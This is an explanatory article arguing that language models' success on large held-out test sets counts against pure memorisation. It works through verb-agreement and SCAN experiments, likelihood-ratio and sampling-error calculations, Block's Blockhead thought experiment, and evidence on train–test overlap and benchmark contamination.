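# Why i.i.d. generalisation to tens of thousands of examples is evidence against pure memorisation by language models

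## Memorisation, heuristics, grammar and the held-out test

In machine learning, i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) generalisation is success on unseen examples that come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. When a language model answers tens of thousands of such examples correctly, this is evidence against pure memorisation, the hypothesis that the model only stores its training examples and returns the stored answers. The argument has no single author and draws on statistics, linguistics and the philosophy of cognitive science. It is strong, but it counts only against pure memorisation, because a model can do more than look up stored answers without having learned anything a linguist would call grammar.

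### Next-word prediction and the held-out set

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the fragment "so long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while "of" gets very little. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

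Modern language models are neural networks, which are made of simple arithmetic units whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start at random values, so the first predictions are no better than chance. Training resembles a guessing game devised by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a hidden passage piece by piece and hears the right answer after each miss. The training program runs the model over billions of words, compares each prediction with the word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable next time. Nobody enters grammar rules or a list of sentences to remember. Any rules or sentences the model has learned are stored in the weights, where a reader cannot simply look them up.

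The training set is the text used to set the model's weights. To find out whether the model has learned anything that carries over to other text, researchers reserve some examples only for testing, called the held-out set or test set. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, require that the two sets not overlap. They call the presence of test sentences in the training data "data contamination", and it makes the score too high.

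A deck of cards can illustrate what "independent and identically distributed" means. Suppose we write a million sentences on cards, shuffle them, and deal 900,000 into a training pile and the rest into a test pile. The cards are identically distributed because each sentence is equally likely to land at any position in the deal, so questions, long sentences and rare verbs appear in both piles at about the same rate. Independence means that one card gives no information about the next. Dealing from a finite deck slightly violates independence, because a card in one pile can't also be in the other, but with a million cards the effect is negligible.

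Real text departs further from the i.i.d. assumption. Sentences from one article share names and topics, so a test example may come from the same paragraph as a training example. Common sentences may also appear several times in the data, and a random split can then put copies in both the training and test sets. Random splitting therefore does not guarantee that test examples are unseen, and researchers have to check.

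A test score is informative about learning only because the test examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. If they could come from anywhere, an adversary could reverse every answer, and a model that had learned the training task perfectly would score zero. But the same assumption limits what the test can show. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, points out that after a random split of SCAN, an artificial language of commands, every test command is new, but the network has usually seen similar ones in training. For decades, researchers in language processing tested generalisation with random splits alone. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), models with near-perfect scores on such splits sometimes fail drastically on out-of-distribution tests, whose examples differ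 systematically from the training data.

### One sentence under four hypotheses

English verbs agree with their subjects, so verb choice can serve as a small test of grammar. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet ___" to illustrate a task in which a network must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The right verb is "are", because the subject is "keys", but the singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb and could lead a network to choose "is". In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) use the same sentence to explain how to test a language model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is".

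Suppose the training set contained only three sentences: "The key is on the table", "The keys are on the table" and "The door to the cabinet is open". Four kinds of model could learn from them.

A lookup table stores each sentence beginning together with the verb that followed it. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares such a system to a printed multiplication table that runs from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12 and has no answer for 13 × 12. "The keys to the cabinet" is not among the stored beginnings, so the table can only guess. Choosing at random between singular and plural would be wrong half the time. In the corpus of Linzen and colleagues, 32% of subjects were plural, so always guessing the singular would be wrong on 32% of new sentences.

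An exemplar model may store the same sentences, but it also has a measure of similarity, which lets it answer a new case from the nearest stored one. Yetman describes a translator of this sort that has no stored entry for "kitty". It returns *chaton* because "kitty" shares more letter pairs with "kitten" than with "cat". The answer can depend heavily on the measure. If the model counts shared words, the closest stored beginning to "The keys to the cabinet" is "The door to the cabinet", so it wrongly answers "is". A measure that gave more weight to the opening noun would have selected "The keys" and produced the correct verb, "are".

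A model built from shallow heuristics, or shortcuts, doesn't need to store any sentences. Its rules rely on surface features and usually give the right answer. Linzen and colleagues discuss the rule "agree with the most recent noun", which yields "is" here. The rule "agree with the first noun" yields the correct answer, "are", but only because the first noun happens to be the subject, so it fails when another noun comes before the subject.

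An induced grammar consists of categories, such as noun, subject and plural, and rules for combining them, which a model has learned from examples. Its rule for verbs is that a verb agrees in number with the main noun of its subject, however many words separate them. This rule gives "are". A model that uses the rule still errs if it misidentifies the subject, or if the language departs from the rule, as in "A number of keys are missing", where the main noun is singular.

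The table below applies these models to four beginnings. The exemplar model in it counts shared words.

| Model | "The keys ___" (stored) | "The small keys ___" | "The keys to the cabinet ___" | "Next to the cabinet the keys ___" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | are | guess | guess | guess |
| Exemplar model | are | are | is (wrong) | is (wrong) |
| Most-recent-noun heuristic | are | are | is (wrong) | are |
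| First-noun heuristic | are | are | are | is (wrong) |
| Induced grammar | are | are | are | are |

The phrase "the small keys" distinguishes the lookup table from the other models, but it doesn't distinguish those models from one another. Many ordinary sentences are like it in that the verb is close to its subject and no other noun could be mistaken for the subject.

These are pure types, and a real model may mix them. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, a research overview, describes networks that learn the common structure of their data and also memorise its oddities, often without performing worse elsewhere. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) examined the internals of language models to see how they choose German definite articles. It found that the models relied on memorised associations for some nouns and contexts, which counts against a strictly rule-based encoding.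 So a model may still memorise a good deal even when there is evidence that it doesn't only memorise.

### Which examples count

"Tens of thousands of examples" can refer to the examples a model trained on or to the unseen examples it answered correctly. These numbers were very different in the experiment by Linzen and colleagues, who collected about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia, trained a network on roughly 121,500 of them and tested it on the other 1.21 million. The network learned only to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, so it was not a general language model. It got 0.83% of the test problems wrong, or about 10,000, and answered the other 1.2 million correctly.

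The evidence against a lookup table comes from the unseen examples, not from the number of training examples. A table with an entry for each of the 121,500 training problems would get them all right, and more training data would only make the table longer. But if none of the 1.21 million test problems had a copy among the training problems, a table that defaulted to the singular would have made about 387,000 errors. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) applies the same principle to text that models generate: "only novel text can illustrate linguistic generalization".

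When a model trains on a very large amount of text, it is hard to be sure that a given test sentence is new. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that Jurafsky and Martin mention, trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. But they also note that even the whole web is too small to give reliable counts for entire sentences, because people keep producing new ones. Baroni makes a similar point about machine translation, where most of the sentences to be translated have probably never occurred before.

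### Behaviour and mechanism

A held-out score measures only a network's behaviour, such as choosing the right verb in 99 of 100 unseen sentences. All four hypotheses are about mechanism, the internal process that produces the behaviour. For example, the network might choose the verb by finding the subject and matching its number.

Cognitive scientists often draw this distinction using the work of David Marr, a vision researcher who distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm it uses and from the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report that several critics object that a language model may match human behaviour and still use a different algorithm. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) are much more favourable to the models in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, but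 they agree that plausible output alone does not show how a model produced it.

No behavioural test could exclude every possible lookup table, because, as Yetman points out, a lookup table can reproduce any finite function. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, retell an example from Ned Block (1981), in which a large team of programmers spends years entering a sensible reply to anything a judge might say. The finished machine, now known as Blockhead, converses as well as an adult but only looks up replies.

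A held-out test can provide evidence against pure memorisation from behaviour alone. Block's programmers foresaw the questions, whereas a pure memoriser's table contains only entries from the training set. Such a table would do no better than guessing on anything new, so a high score on unseen examples contradicts the hypothesis. The score does not rule out an exemplar model, a heuristic or a grammar that would have given the same answers. These incompatible hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, which is a case of underdetermination.

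Descriptions of language models often blur the distinction between task and algorithm. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman notes that this could describe the task of combining words according to their distribution in a body of text, or an algorithm that retrieves entries at random from a stored table. Only the claim about the algorithm conflicts with success on unseen examples. Millière and Buckner also warn against the opposite mistake, which is to say that a model cannot have a certain ability because it merely predicts the next word. They compare this to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a set of hammers striking strings.

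### A short history of the dispute

The debate over rules and statistics is older than language models. In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse order are not, although a statistical model of the time would treat both as equally remote from English. Neural networks became popular as models of the mind in the 1980s, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised them in 1988. They argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John" because thought follows rules over symbols. In their view, neural networks either cannot account for such facts or do so by implementing a system of rules, in which case they add nothing as a theory of thought. Gary Marcus took a more qualified view in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), arguing that some networks do implement rules and that, among networks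 built to model the English past tense, those that came closest to implementing rules performed best.

After OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, the argument moved from small laboratory networks to systems that wrote fluent prose. Marcus objected that GPT-2 captured correlations between words but had no direct way to build a sentence's meaning from its parts. Steven Pinker expected that such a system would lose track of how a sentence had begun and so make agreement errors. The best-known images of the sceptical view are the "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, and the "blurry JPEG" of the web, to which the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT in 2023.

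Researchers in 2026 still disagree widely, though most of their positions concern something subtler than a lookup table. Zimmerman and colleagues gave five models descriptions of invented languages without any sample sentences, found that at least one model clearly followed each rule, and concluded that surface statistics cannot be the whole explanation. Futrell and Mahowald write that current models "do not rely purely on shallow heuristics", while their critics Bolhuis and colleagues call the same models "useless for linguistics". Some researchers still hold something close to the plain memorisation hypothesis. Yetman attributes it to Dentella and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that language models "do not go beyond reproducing input patterns".

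## The argument from held-out success against pure memorisation

Set out in steps, the argument against pure memorisation is:

1. The test examples do not occur in the training data.
2. On an example that does not occur in its training data, a lookup table can only guess.
3. The model answers far more of the test examples correctly than guessing would.
4. Therefore the model is not just a lookup table.

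The claim about guessing is true by definition. A table that returns the answer to the most similar stored example is an exemplar model, and this argument does not count against exemplar models. The model's score must be compared with that of the best available guess. In the agreement task of Linzen and colleagues, a table could default to the singular, so the score to beat is 68% rather than 50%. With text from the web, the assumption that is easiest to doubt is that the test examples are new.

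The word "just" in the conclusion allows for a model that also memorises. Suppose a model gets 90% of new yes/no questions right. If it could reliably answer a share *g* of them and guessed the rest at random, its accuracy would be *g* + (1 − *g*)/2, so *g* would be 80%. The model must therefore answer at least 80% of the questions by some method better than random guessing, but the score doesn't measure how many training examples it has also stored.

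Pure memorisation is a serious hypothesis because neural networks are capable of it. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which networks learned random labels for millions of examples. Random labels follow no rule, so the networks could only have memorised them.

### The version from translation

Lake and Baroni (2018) observe in *Generalization without Systematicity* that the overwhelming majority of sentences, and even of word sequences, occur only once in a large collection of texts. Neural networks still translate well, and Lake and Baroni see this as a sign of strong generalisation abilities. Baroni repeated the argument a year later and wrote that there is "no doubt" that modern networks generalise beyond their training data.

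Both papers base the claim about sentences on a handbook chapter about word frequencies. A draft of that chapter, *Distributions in text* (Baroni, 2006), gives counts for words and short word sequences but not for whole sentences. In the Brown corpus, which contains about a million words of American English, 46% of distinct words and 92% of distinct three-word sequences occur only once. These counts can easily be extended to sentences, because a sentence that contains a sequence found nowhere else in the corpus must also occur only once. Long sentences contain many three-word sequences and are therefore very likely to be unique, though short ones such as "Thank you" will recur.

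The chapter also explains how to estimate the chance that the next word in a corpus has not occurred before. It is roughly the number of words that have occurred exactly once, divided by the length of the corpus. This chance is 2.4% for the Brown corpus and only 0.3% for the written part of the British National Corpus, which has 86 million words. In a large corpus, then, most of the novelty comes from new combinations of words that have already occurred.

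Translation is an imperfect test of the argument because a translation can be partly right. Lake and Baroni trained a small English–French system on 10,000 short sentence pairs and tested it on 1,180 others. It scored 28.6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how much the word sequences in a translation overlap with those in a reference translation. It is hard to estimate what guessing would have scored, because every English sentence began with a phrase such as "I am" or "he is", so even the wrong French sentence could share words with the right one.

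### SCAN's random split

SCAN avoids this difficulty because every command has exactly one right answer. The input is a command in simplified English and the output is the list of actions it calls for, so the answer to "jump left" is a left turn followed by a jump. The language has 13 words and six actions: walk, look, run, jump, turn left and turn right. Its grammar generates a finite set of 20,910 commands because, as *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains, it is not recursive, meaning that it cannot keep placing phrases inside phrases.

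The random split puts a random 80% of the commands in the training set and the rest in the test set. The *scan* page in TensorFlow's catalogue of public datasets lists 16,728 training commands and 4,182 test commands. No command appears in both sets, and the sets do not differ systematically (Dessì and Baroni, 2019, *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*).

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which take in a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They trained each of 180 designs five times, from different starting weights. Each training run had 100,000 steps, and each step showed the network one command with its answer. The best design got 99.8% of the test commands right on average, or all but about 8 of the 4,182. The simplest type of recurrent network never reached 1.5% on the test commands, but it did just as badly on its training commands,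 so it had not memorised them either.

One of the test commands was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice". The correct answer consists of 27 actions: 24 for walking around to the right three times, then two right turns and a jump. The training set did not contain this command, although each half appeared there 83 times, paired with a different phrase.

A lookup table would have almost no chance of producing those 27 actions. For new commands, it would do best by always giving the most common answer in SCAN, which is six left turns in a row (six right turns are equally common). That answer is correct for only 19 of the 20,910 commands, or 0.09%, so the table should get about 4 of the 4,182 test commands right, while the network got about 4,174.

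Lake and Baroni then took the design that did best across all their experiments and retrained it on much smaller samples, still with 100,000 presentations. The table below gives its accuracy on new commands. The other columns follow from the size of the language. A "phrase" is a command without "and" or "after".

| Share of commands in training | Distinct training commands | Average presentations of each | Average occurrences of each phrase | Accuracy on new commands |
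|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 210 | 480 | 4 | about 5% |
| 2% | about 420 | 240 | 8 | about 54% |
| 4% | about 840 | 120 | 16 | about 93% |
| 80% | 16,728 | 6 | 327 | 99.7% |

At 4%, training covered roughly 840 commands and left about 20,000 unseen. Lake and Baroni call the test commands only "new tasks" and don't say how many they scored. The network gave about 18,700 correct answers if they scored all the unseen commands, or about 3,900 if they scored only as many as in the main test set. SCAN may fall well short of tens of thousands of unseen examples, but either result contradicts the lookup-table explanation, because a table with 840 entries should get only about 18 of the 20,000 right. Even when trained on 1% of the commands, the network did more than fifty times as well as the best fixed guess.

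These were small networks that learned a single artificial task. By 2019 the random split was no longer a challenge, and Baroni reports average scores of 100% on it for both better-tuned recurrent networks and the convolutional network (a design without recurrence) that he and Dessì tested.

### A table of 102 phrases

Without "and" and "after", very little of SCAN remains. There are four plain verbs: walk, look, run and jump. Each of them can take a direction, as in "jump left", and "turn" must take one. With two directions, this makes ten more phrases. Each of the ten can also have "opposite" or "around" before the direction, which adds another twenty. The resulting 34 phrases can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", for a total of 34 × 3 = 102. The grammar can then join any phrase to any phrase, including itself, with "and" or "after":

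102 + 2 × 102² = 102 + 20,808 = 20,910

So 99.5% of SCAN commands are pairs drawn from a list of 102 phrases.

A model could store the 102 phrases with their actions and use two rules to join them. For "x and y", it would give the actions for x and then those for y. For "x after y", it would give the actions for y and then those for x. This model would get every command right, even though it stores "jump twice" and "jump thrice" as separate entries and nothing in it connects the word "twice" with doing something two times. The scheme works because SCAN answers can be split into the actions for each phrase. Bastings, Baroni, Weston and colleagues (2018) observe in *Jump to better conclusions* that only "after" requires large-scale reordering, and that it occurs at most once in a command.

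Such a model memorises phrases, but it also has a rule for commands it has never stored, so it is not a pure memoriser in the sense defined earlier. Success on the random split therefore refutes only the hypothesis that the model looks up whole commands. Lake and Baroni also accept that "mix-and-match" strategies are enough to solve the task when training and test commands differ so little.

In the run with 2% of the commands, every phrase in the test set had also occurred in training, eight times on average. A complete phrase table with both rules would have scored 100%, but the network scored 54%. This may be partly because phrases seldom occur alone. A 2% sample contains only about two single-phrase commands, so a learner has to work out from joined commands which actions belong to which phrase. Lake and Baroni call the network's success "an important positive result" but leave its mechanism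 to future work.

The same problem arises in English, where a sentence can be new even though all its three-word sequences appeared in the training data. A model that handles such a sentence correctly can't be relying only on a table of whole sentences, but it could be using a table of phrases and some way of joining them, roughly as statistical translation systems did before neural networks. To find out whether a network has learned what "twice" does, researchers need to withhold more than whole commands from training, as they do in SCAN's "jump" and length splits.

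### How many test examples the argument needs

A guesser can be lucky, so the argument also needs a calculation of how improbable the observed score would be under guessing. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the results under one by their probability under the other. Suppose the task consists of new yes/no questions, and compare a model that is right 90% of the time with a table that is right 50% of the time. Each correct answer favours the model by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, the ratio is

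1.8⁹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶

and if 9,000 of 10,000 are correct, it is

1.8⁹⁰⁰⁰ × 0.2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵⁹⁸.

Nine correct answers out of ten favour the model by about 40 to 1. After 36 correct answers out of 40, the ratio is about 2.5 million, so someone who began by thinking the lookup table a million times more probable would have reason to switch. A better default guess for the table lowers the ratio only a little. In the agreement task, where the table gets 68% right by default and the network got over 99%, a hundred questions at those rates give a ratio of about 10¹⁵.

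The figure of 10¹⁵⁹⁸ overstates how confident we should be, because it assumes that none of the questions was in the training data. The chance that someone made a mistake in preparing the data is far greater than 1 in 10¹⁵⁹⁸. If 80% of the questions were copies of training examples, a lookup table would also score 90%, by getting all the copies right and guessing half of the rest correctly. After the first hundred questions or so, the remaining doubt is about copied questions rather than luck.

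Early examples are therefore enough to rule out the lookup table, and the thousands that follow are useful mainly for distinguishing between rules that do generalise. Suppose a shortcut is right 95% of the time and a better rule 97%. If a model gets 97 of 100 questions right, the likelihood ratio in favour of the better rule is only about 1.6. If it gets 9,700 of 10,000 right, the ratio is about 10²¹.

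A large test is also more likely to include rare constructions. If a shortcut fails only on a construction found in one sentence in a thousand, a test of 100 random sentences has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a test of 10,000 will contain about ten examples. But if two explanations of the model's success predict the same answers throughout the distribution, no number of examples drawn from it can distinguish them.

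### How precisely a score measures accuracy

A test set is a sample, so the score on it will differ somewhat from the model's true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over the whole distribution. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the difference. For *n* independent test examples,

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). With 10,000 examples, *t* is about 0.014, so the score will be within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The bound holds whatever the true accuracy is.

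A different calculation gives a tighter limit when a model makes no errors. If its true error rate is *e*, the probability of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score is unlikely if the error rate is above 3/*n*, which is 0.03% for 10,000 examples.

| Test examples | Hoeffding margin | Upper limit on the error rate after zero errors |
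|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 3% |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 0.003% |

Both limits assume that the researchers chose the model before looking at its test score. Choosing the best of many models by test score favours one that did well on that test set by chance. Lake and Baroni's 99.8% is the best result among 180 designs. For a single design tested on 4,182 commands, the margin would be 2.1 points. A margin that covers all 180 designs at once is 3.3 points, which still leaves a true accuracy of at least 96.5%.

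### Why template items count for less

Researchers often generate test items from templates, for example by putting different nouns into "The ___ near the ___ is/are". A hundred templates with a hundred fillings each give 10,000 items. If the researchers only want to know how accurate a model is on sentences from those templates, and they drew the items at random, all 10,000 count as separate evidence. But the templates usually represent a language with many more constructions, and then items from the same template are partly redundant, because a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right.

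Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of items per template and *ρ* measures how strongly the results within a template agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (completely). If *ρ* is 1, the 10,000 items are worth 100, one for each template. If *ρ* is 0.2, they are worth about 480, and the margin of error grows from 1.4 points to roughly 6.

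SCAN is built entirely from templates. If we treat the four plain verbs as interchangeable, and left and right too, the 102 phrases reduce to 21 patterns. The whole language then has 21 + 2 × 21² = 903 patterns, so the 4,182 test commands contain many near-repetitions. Errors can also cluster by pattern. In one run of another SCAN experiment, Lake and Baroni found that all 45 errors occurred in joined commands that contained either "turn left" or "turn left thrice".

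The lookup table remains implausible after this correction, because even a hundred effective examples at 90% accuracy give a likelihood ratio of 10¹⁶ against guessing. The correction matters when comparing hypotheses with similar accuracy, such as the 95% shortcut and the 97% rule, where the evidence from 10,000 items may shrink to almost nothing.

### Blockhead

No held-out test could show that Blockhead, the machine described in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, only looks up its replies. Its table lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further sentence from the judge, it searches again for conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far. Block concludes that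 the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence in its replies is that of its programmers.

The argument from held-out success does not apply to Blockhead. Blockhead's table contains every possible input, so a tester has nothing to hold out.

The table would be too large to build. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. There would then be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 such sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly, and one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

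Language models are real systems, so limits on their data and storage matter. If a trained model is a lookup table, its entries must come from its training data. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, enough for at most 750 billion sentences of 20 tokens. That is less than 0.1% of Block's 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences, even before counting the ways to combine them into conversations. Storage is also too small, because the model's 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold less than one bit for every hundred of those sentences.

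A Blockhead for SCAN would need only 20,910 entries and would fit easily on any computer, but the limited training data rule it out. The network in the 4% run received the answers to about 840 commands. If its weights did contain a correct entry for nearly every other command, the training process must have worked those entries out from the 840. The network would still have generalised, but during training instead of during the test.

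The argument therefore relies on the model's history as well as its behaviour. Block discusses a similar addition to the behavioural definition of intelligence, a requirement that the system avoid exponentially growing searches. He answers that this requirement gives up the behavioural view because it restricts internal processing. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, holds that the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. The argument from held-out success can leave that dispute open because it concerns only whether a model looks up its answers, not whether it is intelligent.

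Millière and Buckner recommend treating Blockhead as a null hypothesis for language models, a default explanation that researchers try to refute with evidence. They compare this to research on animal minds, where psychologists first try to rule out simple explanations such as reflexes. They think language models are more than Blockheads because the models can blend patterns from their training data into new text. Block himself suggests a more practical machine that combines a fairly small table of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like those of ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. The machine could use the tricks to answer sentences that are not in its table, so it could do better than guessing on a held-out test without having learned a grammar.

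## When test examples are not new

The argument assumes that the test examples are new, but sometimes they are not. In one recent case, a model could write out most of the questions on several popular tests. The effect of overlap between the training data and a test depends on the kind of overlap and how much of the test it covers.

### Five kinds of overlap

An exact duplicate appears word for word in both the training and test sets, so a lookup table can continue it perfectly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage of advertising 61,036 times in the training set of C4, a large collection of web pages, and 61 times in its validation set.

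A near-duplicate differs from another text by a few characters or words. Lee and colleagues give two versions of a sentence that begins "I left for California in 1979 and tracked Cleveland's changes", one with a comma after "1979". If only the version with the comma is in the training set and the version without it is in the test set, a table of sentence beginnings would wrongly predict a comma after "1979" and have no matching entry for the rest of the test sentence.

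A test question can be a paraphrase of a training question. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) lists the test question "who led the conquest of the incas in south america" alongside the training question "conquistador who defeated the incan empire in peru". A lookup table cannot match the two because they are worded differently.

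Texts that share a template differ only in the details filled in. For example, C4 contains advertisements that use the same wording for flights from Halifax to Basel and from Maui to Dubrovnik. A lookup table that stores whole texts would have no entry for the same advertisement with a new pair of cities.

Different questions can also share an answer. For example, "Henry VII" is an answer in both the training and test sets of TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. Shared answers help a lookup table only by improving its default guess for questions it hasn't stored.

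Only exact duplicates let a lookup table do better than guessing, but near-duplicates and paraphrases can help an exemplar model. People who suspect a model of memorising usually have all three in mind, so the next calculation counts them all as copies.

### How many copies would explain a score of 90%

The yes/no calculation in the previous section works for any rate of guessing. If a model gets the copied share *c* of the items right and guesses the rest with a success rate of *g*, its accuracy is

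*c* + (1 − *c*)*g*.

For an accuracy of 90%, *c* must be (0.9 − *g*)/(1 − *g*).

| Type of question | Success rate of guessing | Share of copies needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer, almost impossible to guess | 0% | 90% |
| Four options | 25% | 87% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 80% |
| Verb agreement, always guessing the singular | 68% | 69% |

A few copies are not enough to explain a high score. Removing them directly tests for memorisation, because a memoriser's accuracy on the remaining items should fall to *g*, the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 yes/no questions right, and a search finds that 2,000 of the questions are copies of training examples, all of which it answered correctly. The model got 7,000 of the other 8,000 right, or 87.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

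This result refutes memorisation only if the search was thorough. Suppose there were 8,000 copies and the search missed 6,000 of them. A model that only memorises would get those 6,000 right and guess half of the 2,000 new items correctly, so it would also score 7,000. Memorisation could therefore explain the result if three quarters of the remaining items were copies that the search missed.

### Overlap in older datasets

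Lee and colleagues searched four standard text collections for near-duplicates, which they defined as documents with at least 80% of their text in common after alignment. The training data contained near-duplicates of 4.6% of the validation documents in C4, 4.9% in the news-sentence collection LM1B, 14.4% in the news collection RealNews and 0.7% in a Wikipedia collection. The creators of C4 and RealNews had already removed some duplicates.

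These copies made models look slightly better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Transformer-XL, a language model trained on LM1B, had a perplexity of 10.1 on the near-duplicates and 23.6 on the other validation sentences. Its perplexity on the whole validation set was 21.8, so removing the copies raised it by about 8%.

Overlap had a much larger effect in question answering. Lewis and colleagues studied three randomly split datasets with no exact duplicate questions. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each and found a training question with the same meaning and answer for 28% to 34% of them. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. Between 58% and 72% of all test questions had an answer that also occurred in training.

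The table below gives the percentage of correct answers on one of the datasets, Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. BART and T5-11B are neural networks that answer without consulting documents, while Fusion-in-Decoder first retrieves passages from Wikipedia. The nearest-neighbour program finds the most similar training question and returns its answer.

| System | All questions | Paraphrase in training | Only the answer in training | Answer not in training |
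|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

BART did about as well as a program that only retrieves stored answers, and about 22 of its 26.5 points came from paraphrased questions. No question was an exact duplicate, so a strict lookup table could only have guessed. BART therefore beat guessing on technically new questions but generalised little. However, trivia is an unusually hard test of generalisation, because no rule yields the name of an actor or a conquistador, and a system must already have been exposed to the fact somewhere.

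### The case against random splits

Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick argued in 2019 that researchers should test language systems on several random splits instead of one standard split. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits make systems look too accurate. On all seven tasks they studied, systems performed worse on newly collected samples of similar text than on random splits.

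In one task, a classifier had to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on random splits, but only 45% fewer on sentences from a new collection of books. Søgaard and colleagues also tried adversarial splits, which put the test examples as far from the training examples as possible. On four tasks, classifiers still did better on these splits than on the new samples.

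Researchers still make the same criticism. In *Splytters* (2026), a classifier scored 98% on a random split of a simple artificial dataset and between 59% and 91% on five adversarial splits. Such drops don't show that a classifier is a lookup table, because a lookup table would also fail on the random split unless the test set contained copies of training examples.

### Contamination in current models

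Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, looked for copied test items without access to the training data. They gave four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, some solved examples and a test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the next four programming problems in order with their solutions, including the misspelling "examble".

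Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if a model wrote out the complete question, any options and the correct answer. By this standard, 96% of the programming test HumanEval, 80% of the school mathematics test GSM8K and 35% of the graduate-level science test GPQA had leaked to ERNIE. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9%, 0.8% and zero.

Removing the detected copies leaves only six problems on HumanEval, too few to be useful. On GSM8K it leaves 263, of which ERNIE got about 227 right, or 86%, compared with 91% on the whole test. The answers to these problems are numbers that are hard to guess, so a lookup table could match ERNIE's score only if about 86% of them were undetected copies. DeepSeek scored 84% on the whole GSM8K test with almost no detected leaks.

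On GPQA, ERNIE's accuracy was 59% overall and 50% on the items without a detected leak. Guessing would give 25%, so if ERNIE could only recall answers or guess, about a third of those items would have to be undetected copies. DeepSeek scored 51% with no detected leaks. The leaks probably raised ERNIE's score, but they probably don't fully explain it. Qin and colleagues caution that failing to find copies does not prove the training data were clean.

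They also report that ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks falls from 85% to 69% when they mark every leaked item as wrong. This assumes that ERNIE would have failed all of those items, so the 69% is not an estimate of how it would have done without the leaks.

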